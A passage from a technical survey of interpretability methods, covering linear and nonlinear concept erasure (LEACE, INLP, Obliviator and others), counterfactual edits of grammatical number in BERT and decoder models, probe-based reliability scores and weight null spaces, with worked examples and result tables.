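To see the formula at work, take the activation (z + n, n) again, where z is the property and n is an unrelated quantity, and let each be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The activations for z = +1 are (2, 1) and (0, −1), and those for z = −1 are (0, 1) and (−2, −1). The overall average is zero, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the covariance with z is C = (1, 0). LEACE edits (2, 1) as follows:

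1. **Whiten.** Σ^{−1/2} has rows (2, −1)/√5 and (−1, 3)/√5, and turns (2, 1) into (3, 1)/√5. In these new coordinates the data has variance 1 in every direction.
2. **Project.** The covariance with z becomes (2, −1)/√5, a vector of length one. The whitened activation has coordinate (3·2 − 1·1)/5 = 1 along it, so the part to remove is (2, −1)/√5.
3. **Unwhiten and subtract.** Σ^{1/2} has rows (3, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5, and turns that part into (1, 0). Subtracting it from (2, 1) leaves (1, 1).

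The same steps turn (0, 1) into (1, 1) and the other two activations into (−1, −1). Each class now consists of the same two points, so no information about z remains.

LEACE moved these points horizontally onto the diagonal line through (1, 1). This is an oblique projection because the points reach the line at 45 degrees instead of at right angles. An orthogonal projection that deletes the same direction would set the first coordinate to zero. That also erases z, but it moves the points an average squared distance of 2, compared with 1 for LEACE. LEACE can move them less because erasure fixes only the direction to delete, so the experimenter can choose a line closer to the data, such as the diagonal. An orthogonal projection finds the nearest point only once the line is given.

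An oblique projection can lengthen activations, as when (0, 1) became (1, 1). In early experiments on whole models, this growth compounded at some layers until the computation failed. To prevent this, Belrose and colleagues blended LEACE with an orthogonal projection wherever LEACE alone would have increased the activations' total variance. The blend still sends C to zero, so LEACE's guarantee still holds.

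They compared LEACE with a version of an earlier method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), that deletes all the directions in C by orthogonal projection. This version gives the same guarantee as LEACE, and for two classes it is equivalent to mean projection. Unlike LEACE, it does not adjust for correlations between coordinates, and it sets the deleted coordinates to zero rather than to their average.

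### Part of speech in single layers of BERT

Belrose and colleagues first repeated amnesic probing on BERT, using 18 coarse part-of-speech tags. They erased the tags from the unmasked activations at one layer, ran the remaining layers, and measured how well BERT reproduced the words. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE. After INLP, a linear classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

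INLP edits hurt BERT's performance most at layer 6. LEACE edits had only mild effects up to layer 8 and caused the largest drop at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues conclude that part of speech affects BERT's output mainly at layer 11, although linear probes predict part of speech best from earlier layers.

The smaller edit is better evidence, as the re-run by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also suggests. But the peak at layer 6 is not typical of INLP, whose effect peaked at layer 11 in the original experiment. As in that experiment, a late peak may only reflect how few layers remain to repair the edit.

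### Concept scrubbing

Erasing the property at every layer takes away most of this opportunity for repair. Belrose and colleagues call the procedure concept scrubbing. One can't simply fit an eraser to each layer of the intact model and switch them all on together, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. Scrubbing therefore works through the model in order:

1. Collect the inputs to the first layer and fit LEACE to them.
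2. Apply the edit and run the layer on the edited activations.
3. Fit a new LEACE edit to the inputs of the next layer, which now come from a scrubbed layer, and continue to the end.

The researchers fitted the edits on about 4.2 million tokens and tested them on another 4.2 million. The text came from the Pile, which is Pythia's training data, and a public reconstruction of LLaMA's training data. They used a tagging program to label the parts of speech. They applied each edit directly after normalisation, which rescales activations before a block processes them. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions at every layer, drawing new ones for each batch of text.

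The table gives each model's loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode a byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better. The unigram baseline predicts each token only from its overall frequency.

| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Unigram baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
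| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing part of speech with LEACE raises loss by 1.0 to 1.3 bits per byte in LLaMA and 1.6 to 2.9 in Pythia, while removing random directions has almost no effect. Belrose and colleagues call this strong evidence that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. Using SAL instead raises loss more in every model, which they attribute to SAL disturbing other useful information.

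### Can the loss of part of speech explain the damage?

After scrubbing with LEACE, three of the four Pythia models do worse than the unigram baseline, and after SAL all seven models do. The baseline uses no information about the context, including its parts of speech. A model adapted to the missing information could always match the baseline by predicting from word frequencies. The models that do worse give the actual next tokens less probability than the baseline does, which means they are often confidently wrong. Their weights are fixed and are now processing activations unlike any in training.

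A rough calculation suggests how much the loss should rise when part-of-speech information is removed. Suppose scrubbing only stopped the model from using context to predict the next part of speech, so that it had to rely on how common each tag is but still predicted words within each category as well as before. With 18 tags, the loss would rise by at most log₂ 18 ≈ 4.2 bits per token. Tokens in these models average three to four bytes, so the rise would be at most 1.0 to 1.4 bits per byte. The actual figure would be lower because some tags are much more common than others and even an intact model is often unsure of the next one.

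LLaMA's losses are around this upper limit, and Pythia's are all above it. These losses don't prove that scrubbing has side effects, because a model that confuses the parts of speech of *earlier* words could also make other errors, such as mistaking who did what to whom. But it would be a mistake to take the Pythia figures as the value of grammatical information. They also don't rise or fall consistently with model size, since the 1.4B model does best after scrubbing and the 6.9B model does worst. The LLaMA models all still beat the unigram baseline by at least 0.9 bits, so they still make good use of context.

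The comparison with SAL also indicates that the fixed weights are very sensitive to *how* an edit removes part of speech. At a given layer, SAL and LEACE remove the same information, just as mean projection and LEACE do, but they change the rest of the representation differently. Compounded over the layers of LLaMA 7B, that difference accounts for a gap of 1.5 bits per byte, more than the whole effect of LEACE. LEACE reduces this problem, but the experiment doesn't show that it eliminates it.

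The random control is as easy to pass here as it was in BERT. Scrubbing 18 arbitrary groups of words would show how much harm comes from making individual words harder to tell apart, but Belrose and colleagues don't report that test.

One could also measure which other properties disappear along with part of speech. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, propose a score for this. They define m_B as the amount by which a probe for property B improves on a constant guess, erase property A with LEACE, and compute

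interference of A with B = 1 − (m_B after erasing A) / (m_B before)

If the probe's improvement falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the interference is 0.75. Computing this score for part of speech and another property, such as word frequency or sentence position, would show whether removing part of speech also makes that property harder for a probe to read, but not whether the model uses it.

### What equal averages leave behind

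LEACE guarantees equal averages only for the activations used to fit it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe trained on those activations will end up at chance by construction. Its failure is therefore not evidence that the edit works on new data. If LEACE is fitted on millions of tokens, the equality should carry over well to similar text. In a different kind of text, such as poetry or computer code, nouns and verbs may have different averages, and the edit may no longer equalise them.

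He and colleagues also show that averages can be equal overall but unequal within groups. In their example, a hospital might share numerical representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, while hiding whether the patient has a chest tube, which is common among patients with a collapsed lung. After LEACE erased information about the chest tube, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

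They prove that this is unavoidable when the two labels are correlated. Suppose that in each diagnosis group, patients with and without a tube have the same average, m₁ for those with a collapsed lung and m₀ for the rest. If a share π₁ of tube patients and a share π₀ of other patients have a collapsed lung, the overall averages with and without a tube differ by

(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀)

For this to be zero when π₁ ≠ π₀, m₁ must equal m₀, which removes all linear information about the diagnosis.

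The same holds for language, where nouns are more common after "the" than elsewhere. If an edit erases the distinction between nouns and other words, but a linear probe can still detect whether the previous word was "the", then the average representation of nouns must still differ from that of other words, either after "the" or in other positions. A later block that behaves differently after "the" could use this difference.

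*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that two simple classifiers in sequence can recover erased information. For example, four clusters of activations could sit at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in one class and the other two in a second. Both classes average to (0, 0), so linear erasure has nothing to remove. But a linear classifier with four outputs can identify the corner by using the four cluster centres as its weight vectors and choosing the highest score. A second classifier then only has to look up that corner's label.

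This undermines the argument that, because only a matrix multiplication remains after BERT's last layer, linear erasure is enough there. Choosing the highest of the thousands of scores from that multiplication is not a linear operation, and the choice can reveal the property even though the scores themselves cannot, since their averages are the same for every class.

When the later classifier has only two possible outputs, there is no such leak. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this for a simplified type of classifier with only two levels of confidence. Chaining two of these gives another classifier of the same type, so if the chain could recover the property, a single linear classifier could too.

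Ravfogel and colleagues tested both cases on BERT's representations of short online biographies, after using an adversarial method to linearly erase the subject's gender. Ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions leaked very little about gender. Classifiers with four to eight outputs recovered almost all the gender information, but only because the researchers had trained them to do so, using arbitrary output categories that did not correspond to professions. The experiment shows that gender information survives linear erasure and is easy to recover, but not that a model trained for another purpose would recover it.

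A transformer can do so because each feed-forward block contains thousands of nonlinear units, and four would be enough for the four-corner example. Scrubbing erases linearly readable information about part of speech before each block, but a block may still compute the part of speech internally and use it. The figures for LLaMA and Pythia could therefore understate the models' reliance on part of speech, even as side effects inflate them.

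### Erasing nonlinear traces

Belrose and colleagues doubted that a general solution exists. They note that in the worst case an activation could hold a property in encrypted form, and that erasing it is probably at least as hard as finding it. Several groups have since made progress on less extreme cases. Their main test is to remove gender from BERT's representations of about 400,000 biographies, each labelled with one of 28 professions, and then train small neural networks to predict both gender and profession. Always guessing the more common gender would be correct 53.5 percent of the time.

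Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, begin with an orthogonal version of LEACE, which removes one dimension. They then train a second projection to make the whole distribution of activations the same for men and women. They measure the remaining difference with maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Without LEACE, they had difficulty training the projection to remove the strong linear signal. With LEACE, a nonlinear probe's accuracy on gender fell from 99.4 to 55.9 percent, but the method kept only 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy on profession fell from 80.0 to 65.5 percent.

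*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) drops the requirement that the edit be a projection. Some older methods map activations into a larger space of nonlinear functions and erase the property linearly there. This stops linear classifiers in that space from recovering the property, but not more complex ones. Obliviator instead trains a series of small networks that gradually reduce the statistical dependence between the activations and the property. In the paper's tests on gender and on race (inferred from dialect), nonlinear probes scored 8 to 14 points above chance after the best earlier method and close to chance after Obliviator.

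With access to the profession labels, Obliviator erased gender from the activations of DeepSeek's 7B model with only a mild loss of accuracy on profession, while BERT lost much more. Akbari and colleagues infer that the loss depends on how a model entangles gender and profession, and not just on how the two are related in the world.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an autoencoder whose encoder e turns an activation h into a code and whose decoder d rebuilds h from the code and the true label c. The training penalises both reconstruction errors and dependence between the code and the label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the label, the code keeps everything else in the activation. The proof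 doesn't guarantee that training will meet these conditions.

The table compares results for BERT, in percent. Simai and colleagues ran these Obliviator tests, and the figures for Obliviator and the autoencoder are approximate. The studies used different probes, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9 | 65.5 |
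| Saillenfest and Lemberger, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | 56 | 56 |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | 56 | 61 |
| Simai and colleagues | 56 | 74 |

On a small LLaMA model, Simai and colleagues kept about 81 percent accuracy on profession, but the probe for gender still reached about 63 percent.

These methods would be hard to apply to part of speech. Simai and colleagues assume in their proof that the property is independent of everything else in the activation, and they acknowledge that without this independence, it is impossible to fully erase the property while fully preserving the rest. A word's part of speech depends so heavily on the word itself that removing every nonlinear trace of it would destroy much of the word's identity, which a language model needs whether or not it uses part of speech.

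Testing whether a model uses information also requires an edited activation that the model's later layers can process. Obliviator and the encoder produce codes in a new coordinate system, which those layers cannot process. Saillenfest and Lemberger's projection stays in the original space, but it deletes more than 600 dimensions, which is more than INLP removed from BERT in 20 rounds.

The autoencoder's decoder offers a way back into the original space, though not to an activation without the property. It always needs some label, so the experimenter can only ask what the activation would have been with a different one. Simai and colleagues did this in Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, to make its text less toxic. They changed each final-layer activation h to

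h′ = h + d(e(h), c′) − d(e(h), c)

where c is the label "toxic" and c′ is "non-toxic". The average toxicity score of the text fell from 0.163 to 0.074, while perplexity rose from 3.44 to 3.81.

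## Changing singular to plural inside BERT

Counterfactual interventions change a property's value instead of deleting it. English subject-verb agreement suits them because the subject's number decides between two forms of the verb. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the missing verb should be "locks". If an edit makes the subject plural in BERT's activations and BERT then predicts "lock", the edit has caused the specific error the experimenter expected. General damage to the activations would also lower BERT's accuracy, but it would not reliably switch its predictions from the correct verb form to the other one.

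### Pushing an activation across the boundary

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, turned INLP into a method for such edits, called AlterRep. INLP yields a set of directions w_i, which are perpendicular unit vectors. Suppose a positive coordinate along each one indicates plural and a negative coordinate singular. Any activation is the sum of its components along these directions and a remainder h_N in the null space:

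h = h_N + Σ_i (w_i·h) w_i

INLP keeps only h_N. AlterRep puts the other components back, all on the same side:

h_plural = h_N + α Σ_i |w_i·h| w_i

h_singular = h_N − α Σ_i |w_i·h| w_i

Suppose an activation has coordinates 3 and −1 along two such directions. With α = 1, the plural edit changes them to 3 and 1, and the singular edit changes them to −3 and −1. INLP sets both to 0. A larger α moves the activation further from the boundary.

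Ravfogel and colleagues first used AlterRep on relative clauses. In "the skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb lies outside the clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". They used INLP to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. Their training sentences were all in the past tense, where most verbs have one form for singular and plural, so these directions were unlikely to encode number. They then edited the activation at the blank to represent the blank as inside the clause. If BERT uses clause boundaries, it should now tend to make the verb agree with "officers".

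In layers 5 to 8, the edit raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points, as predicted. The opposite edit lowered that probability by at most 2 points, but it was only 8 percent before the edit. Among sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the opposite edit lowered it by up to 16 points. Neither edit had a significant effect when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause, and edits along random directions did not produce the predicted pattern. A probe could detect relative clauses in every layer, but only edits in the middle layers had the predicted effect on the verb.

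This pattern is better evidence that BERT uses the information than a drop in accuracy, because it appears only where the clause boundary matters in English grammar. However, the unaffected sentences are also easier, so general damage might be less visible in them.

### Where BERT needs the subject's number

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, used deletion to trace how number information gets from the subject to the verb. They applied INLP to one layer at a time, at either the subject noun or the blank where the verb belongs. The table shows the drop in BERT's agreement accuracy in percentage points. Layer 0 is the word vectors before BERT adds context.

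| Layer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number deleted at the noun | 32 | 27 | 28 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number deleted at the blank | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

From layer 1 on, deleting equally many random directions lowered performance by at most one point. Lasri and colleagues conclude that BERT passes on the noun's number in the first eight layers. Deleting number information at the blank in layer 6 does little harm, presumably because later layers can recover it from the rest of the sentence, which the edit left unchanged.

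Information about the noun's number reaches the blank mostly indirectly, through other words. Accuracy fell by at most about 10 points when Lasri and colleagues stopped the blank from attending to the noun over a range of layers, but by up to about 40 points when they stopped every word from attending to it.

They also swapped the directions between positions. Deleting the directions that encode number in verbs did no harm at the noun, nor did deleting the noun directions at the blank. This is a stricter control than deleting random directions, since both sets encode number in some words. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together predicted number perfectly even at the blank, yet deleting its directions there had little effect. This probe is a real counterpart to the (1, 0) probe in the two-coordinate example.

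### Scoring an edit with a separate probe

These experiments assume that the edit changed number and little else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested both parts of this assumption. They edited BERT's activation at the blank in Wikipedia sentences from the same agreement corpus. The edit was meant to change the subject's number while preserving the number of another noun directly before the verb, such as "keys" in the example.

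Canby and colleagues used 40 percent of the sentences to train the probes that guide the edits, another 40 percent to train validation probes, and the rest, about 305,000 sentences, for testing. The validation probes are used only to check the results of edits. In ordinary text, the grammatical numbers of the two nouns are correlated, so a probe for one might partly rely on the other. They removed this correlation from the validation probes' training data but left it in the editing probes' data to make the test realistic.

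Let P̂ be the validation probe's probabilities for the target property after the edit. The distance between two sets of probabilities is their total variation, δ(P, Q) = ½ Σ_z |P(z) − Q(z)|. For a replacement, the goal P* gives the new value a probability of 1, and completeness is

C = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

This equals the probability that the probe assigns to the new value. For a deletion, the goal is the uniform distribution U over the property's k possible values:

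C = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) δ(P̂, U)

With two values and a probability p for plural, this becomes 1 − 2|p − ½|, which is 1 if the probe gives singular and plural equal probability and 0 if it gives either one a probability of 1.

Selectivity compares the probabilities for the *other* property before and after the edit, P_before and P_after:

S = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before)/m

where m is the largest shift possible from P_before. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the shift is 0.3, m is 0.9 and selectivity is 0.67. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

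R = 2CS/(C + S)

An edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1, but its completeness and reliability are 0 if the probe was certain of the original value.

### Six ways of editing number

Canby and colleagues compared AlterRep with three gradient-based edits and two deletion methods, INLP and RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure). RLACE trains a linear classifier and a projection against each other to find the r directions whose deletion leaves the best classifier with the highest loss.

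Gradient-based edits work with a nonlinear probe, whose boundary may curve. For each activation, the experimenter computes how the probe's loss L for the answer "plural" changes with each entry, and then shifts the entries to lower that loss. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step:

h′ = h − ε sign(∇_h L)

Almost all 768 entries in BERT's representation therefore move by ε, even those that barely affect the probe. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes 40 smaller steps and keeps every entry within ε of its starting value. AutoAttack combines several search methods. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) cautions that such edits offer fewer theoretical guarantees against damage to other properties.

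The table gives the results for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear replacement | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear replacement | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
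| INLP | Linear deletion | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear deletion | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep also had the largest effect on BERT's predictions. BERT chose the right verb form 98.6 percent of the time before the edit and, at most settings, almost always chose the wrong one after it. Canby and colleagues found that more reliable edits generally changed behaviour more, which they take as support for their measure. But this comparison favours replacement, because a perfect replacement makes every answer wrong, whereas a perfect deletion leaves BERT to use a default form. About 70 percent of the subjects are singular, so always choosing the singular verb would lower accuracy by only about 29 points.

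That figure also gives a way to judge deletion by its effect on the model. In Lasri and colleagues' experiment, INLP lowered BERT's score by 29 points at layer 10 and 33 at layer 11, about the drop expected if BERT had lost the subject's number entirely.

### Can a noun have no number?

AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, but AlterRep scores 1.00 on completeness and INLP scores 0.33. Canby and colleagues argue that the idea of deletion is at fault. In English, "the boy with the keys" can be changed to "the boys with the keys", but its number can't be deleted, because every English noun in a sentence is singular or plural. Deletion therefore produces an activation that no input would produce.

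They add that the validation probes never saw such activations in training and may not transfer to them. If so, the low score may reflect probe error rather than number information left in the activation. A completeness of 0.33 means that the probe still gives one option, singular or plural, a probability of about 0.83 on average, but the formula doesn't check whether that option is correct.

The activation (z + n, n) from the discussion of LEACE shows how this can happen, with z as grammatical number. An accurate validation probe would subtract the second coordinate from the first to get z. After an orthogonal projection to (0, n), the probe computes −n and confidently predicts singular or plural based on n, which is unrelated to number. Completeness is close to 0, even though the projection removed all information about z. LEACE turns the same activation into (n, n), so the probe computes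 0. Completeness is then 1 if an output of 0 means that singular and plural are equally likely.

Canby and colleagues found that INLP and RLACE score badly. They did not test LEACE or mean projection, so it is still unknown whether deletion methods that change the representations less would also score badly.

The fifty-fifty target is also debatable. If a validation probe output 69.8 percent, the share of singular subjects in the data, for every edited activation, its output would reveal nothing about the individual sentence, yet the edit's completeness would be only 0.60. Canby and colleagues reply that there is no reason to expect this share from a probe never trained on edited activations. That is true, but there is no particular reason to expect fifty-fifty either.

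A better defence of frozen probes is that BERT's later weights are frozen too. If an edited activation causes errors in a frozen probe, it may cause similar errors in BERT. A low probe score is then a warning about side effects, even if it is a poor measure of what information remains.

English does have something close to a noun without number. "The deer in the park" could refer to one deer or several, so an activation computed from these words should not reveal the number. Such phrases would be a good way to check the validation probes, which should assign about equal probability to singular and plural.

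Another possibility is that models represent number as the presence or absence of plural. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained SAEs on the word vectors of Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They swapped the values of individual features between matched singular and plural sentences and measured how much of the difference in verb preference each swap accounted for. All but one of the features that mattered in these tests had high values for plural nouns and low values for singular ones.

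In Pythia, on sentences such as "the men that the dog sees", giving the strongest feature its singular value closed 64 percent of the gap. Giving the feature its plural value in a singular sentence closed only 21 percent. The corresponding figures were 56 and 26 percent in Gemma, but the pattern was reversed in Llama, at 46 and 69 percent. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that singular is the default and plural the marked value. They also point out that SAE training discourages negative feature values, so the dictionary may be biased towards descriptions in terms of presence and absence.

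They did not test whether BERT works this way, but if it does, removing the plural marking from "boys" would produce the representation of "boy". That activation has a natural counterpart, but the completeness formula for deletions would give it a score near 0, because the probe would assign nearly all its probability to singular.

### What the scores leave out

This test measures selectivity using only one other property, so an edit could destroy much other information without lowering the selectivity score. That property is present in only about 17 percent of the sentences. Its validation probe was 88.4 percent accurate, while always guessing singular would be about 81.5 percent accurate.

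*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) contains an equation that suggests a broader measure. It splits an activation H into a part H_∥ inside the property's subspace and a part H_⊥ at right angles to it. Let X be the word to predict and C the property, and write I(X; H | C = c) for the information that H gives about X when the property has the value c. Then

I(X; H | C = c) − I(X; H_⊥ | C = c) = I(X; H_∥ | C = c)

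The left side is the information about the word that deleting the subspace removes. Since the property's value is fixed, none of this information is about the property, so the left side measures how much other information is lost without requiring a list of other properties. It would be zero for a perfectly selective subspace. The equation holds if the two parts are independent given c, and also given both c and the word, which may not be true of real activations.

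The scores also vary by layer. Gradient-based edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. INLP and RLACE came last in almost every layer. FGSM and PGD at layer 4 had the best balance of completeness and selectivity in the study. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent number less linearly in its earlier layers, and caution against generalising from evidence of linear representations in the final layer.

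But all these edits were made at the blank, where Lasri and colleagues found that deleting number lowered BERT's score by at most one point in layers 1 to 8. The most reliable edits therefore change a representation that BERT apparently does not need. Replacing the number there might still affect the output, but Canby and colleagues report changes in BERT's predictions only for the final layer. Reliability measures an edit's quality using a validation probe, so a separate test is needed to show whether the model uses what the edit changed.

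### Keeping only the probe's directions

If a model's output doesn't change after deletion, the model may have other copies of the deleted information. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues ran into this problem in natural language inference in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023). They used sentence pairs in which the second sentence replaces a noun phrase with a more general, more specific or unrelated one. "She bought an apple" implies "she bought fruit", but "she didn't buy an apple" does not imply "she didn't buy fruit". Whether the first sentence implies the second depends on exactly two properties, which are how the two phrases are related and whether the context preserves or reverses the direction of inference (its monotonicity).

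They applied INLP to the vector that enters the final classifier of several BERT and RoBERTa models (RoBERTa is a variant of BERT). In one RoBERTa model with an accuracy of 79.8 percent, deleting either property changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and deleting both changed it by 0.3 points. Even deleting the correct answer lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, though in another RoBERTa model it lowered accuracy by 16.5 points.

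The result for the correct answer shows a flaw in the test. After the deletion, a newly trained linear probe predicted the answer with about 41 percent accuracy, while the model's own classifier still reached 78 percent. Rozanova and colleagues describe the model's last layer as linear. If so, a linear classifier can still recover the supposedly deleted answer, and the new probe failed to find it. If the model's classifier is not linear, it may be using nonlinear information that INLP leaves behind. In both cases, an unchanged output is weak evidence about whether the model uses the property.

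Rozanova and colleagues then deleted everything except the directions that INLP had found, a method they call mnestic probing. Suppose an activation is (z, z) and the model's output is the sum of the coordinates. Deleting either coordinate leaves the sign of the output unchanged, so deletion alone suggests that the model needs neither. Keeping only either coordinate also gives the right sign, which shows that the model can use each. If the model used only the second coordinate, keeping only the first would give an output of zero.

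As they kept more of the directions INLP found for the correct answer, or for the two properties combined, accuracy rose much faster than with random directions. It rose almost as fast with the directions for the relation between the phrases. With the directions for monotonicity, it did not rise clearly faster than with random ones, so this test does not establish that the models use monotonicity, even though the task requires it.

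In the random control, keeping three random directions sometimes matched the full model's accuracy and sometimes gave far lower accuracy, so a single random draw is a poor baseline. Keeping directions also tests only whether they are enough for the model's classifier. Because a few random directions can be enough too, success with the chosen directions is weak evidence that the model normally depends on them.

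### Using the model's own output to guide the edit

A probe may find directions that the model does not use, as the mixed noun-and-verb probe did in BERT. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, therefore edit activations without a probe, while the model is generating text. Their method, hidden-state driven margin intervention (HDMI), raises the score of a target word such as "are" relative to the original word "is". At the final layer, each score is the product of the activation with one row of the output matrix. The direction that widens the margin fastest is the difference between the two rows:

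d = w_are − w_is

Each step adds a small multiple of d to the activation. At earlier layers, the method computes the corresponding gradient through the rest of the network.

Khorasani and colleagues scored the edits with Canby and colleagues' measures, using the same agreement corpus and two models that generate text left to right. The table gives results for the final layer.

| Method | Llama-3-8B completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Pythia-70M completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
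|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

HDMI is the most reliable method in both models, while AlterRep's advantage over the gradient-based edits disappears in Pythia. A variant of HDMI looks several words ahead. When the user asked for "were" instead of "was" in "Today, he was upset", the model also changed "he" to "we" and wrote "Today, we were upset". Khorasani and colleagues illustrate this variant with selected examples and report that it is sensitive to its settings and sometimes fails.

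HDMI has a clear advantage over probe-dependent methods for controlling the output, but it is a circular test of whether the model uses number information. The edit is designed to raise the score of "are", so the output would shift towards "are" even if the model had never computed the subject's number. The informative result is that a separate probe's prediction of number also changes.

Results from the final layer are hard to interpret because BERT chooses the verb form that matches the subject 98.6 percent of the time. A probe trained to detect the subject's number from the final activation at the blank could instead be detecting which verb form BERT is about to produce. AlterRep's perfect completeness in that layer is ambiguous for the same reason. Lasri and colleagues' edits at the noun in the early layers are better evidence that BERT uses the *subject's* number, because they are made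 at a different word and before the model has chosen a verb.

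## Information that later weights cannot read

The null spaces in the previous sections belonged to probes, but a model's own weight matrices have null spaces too. A block reads an activation h by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. If Wδ = 0, then

W(h + δ) = Wh + Wδ = Wh

so adding or removing δ changes nothing that the block computes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses this equation to define activity in the null space of the weights. If δ lies in the null space of every matrix that reads the activation, it cannot affect the output, however well a probe decodes a property from it.

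The equation is firmer evidence of non-use than an ablation that has no effect, because it follows from the weights alone and holds for every input. An ablation covers only the inputs that the experimenter tried, and a backup copy or later repair may hide its effect. However, the equation concerns only one component of one activation, and the model may still use the same property from a copy elsewhere.

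### Where exact null spaces exist

A feed-forward block, or MLP, expands the activation into a longer hidden vector, applies a nonlinear function to it, and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_out. In GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, the hidden vector has 3,072 entries and the residual stream has 768. Only W_out reads the hidden vector. Since W_out has 768 rows, its null space has at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions, or three quarters of the hidden space. The part of the hidden vector that lies in this null space has no effect on the rest of the model.

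Many more weights read the residual stream: the query, key and value matrices of every attention head in later layers, every later MLP, and the matrix that produces the final scores. In GPT-2 small, one head's query matrix has only 64 rows, but the twelve heads of a layer have 768 between them, enough to span the whole space. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, looked for a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that the query matrices of all later heads cannot read, and found none.

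Researchers therefore use approximate null spaces. They include directions that a matrix shrinks strongly, or they consider only the later weights that matter for a task. Neither approach guarantees that later weights cannot read the information.

Normalisation can let information that the output matrix cannot read directly affect the output, because it rescales an activation according to its total length. Suppose it scales activations to length one and the output matrix reads only the first coordinate. The matrix then receives 1 from (3, 0) but 0.6 from (3, 4), although only the second coordinate changed. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in GPT-2 small and LLaMA2 7B that write mainly into the approximate null space of the output matrix. Through normalisation, they change the model's confidence without changing which token it predicts. *Transformers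 Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that this mechanism is absent from models without normalisation.

### A patch that opens an unused route

Null spaces can also mislead an experimenter who edits activations. Activation patching runs a model on one input and replaces an activation, or part of it, with its value from another input. To patch along a single direction v of length one, the experimenter computes

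h′ = h + (v·h_s − v·h)v

where h_s is the activation from the other input, the source. This is a counterfactual intervention whose new value comes from a real example.

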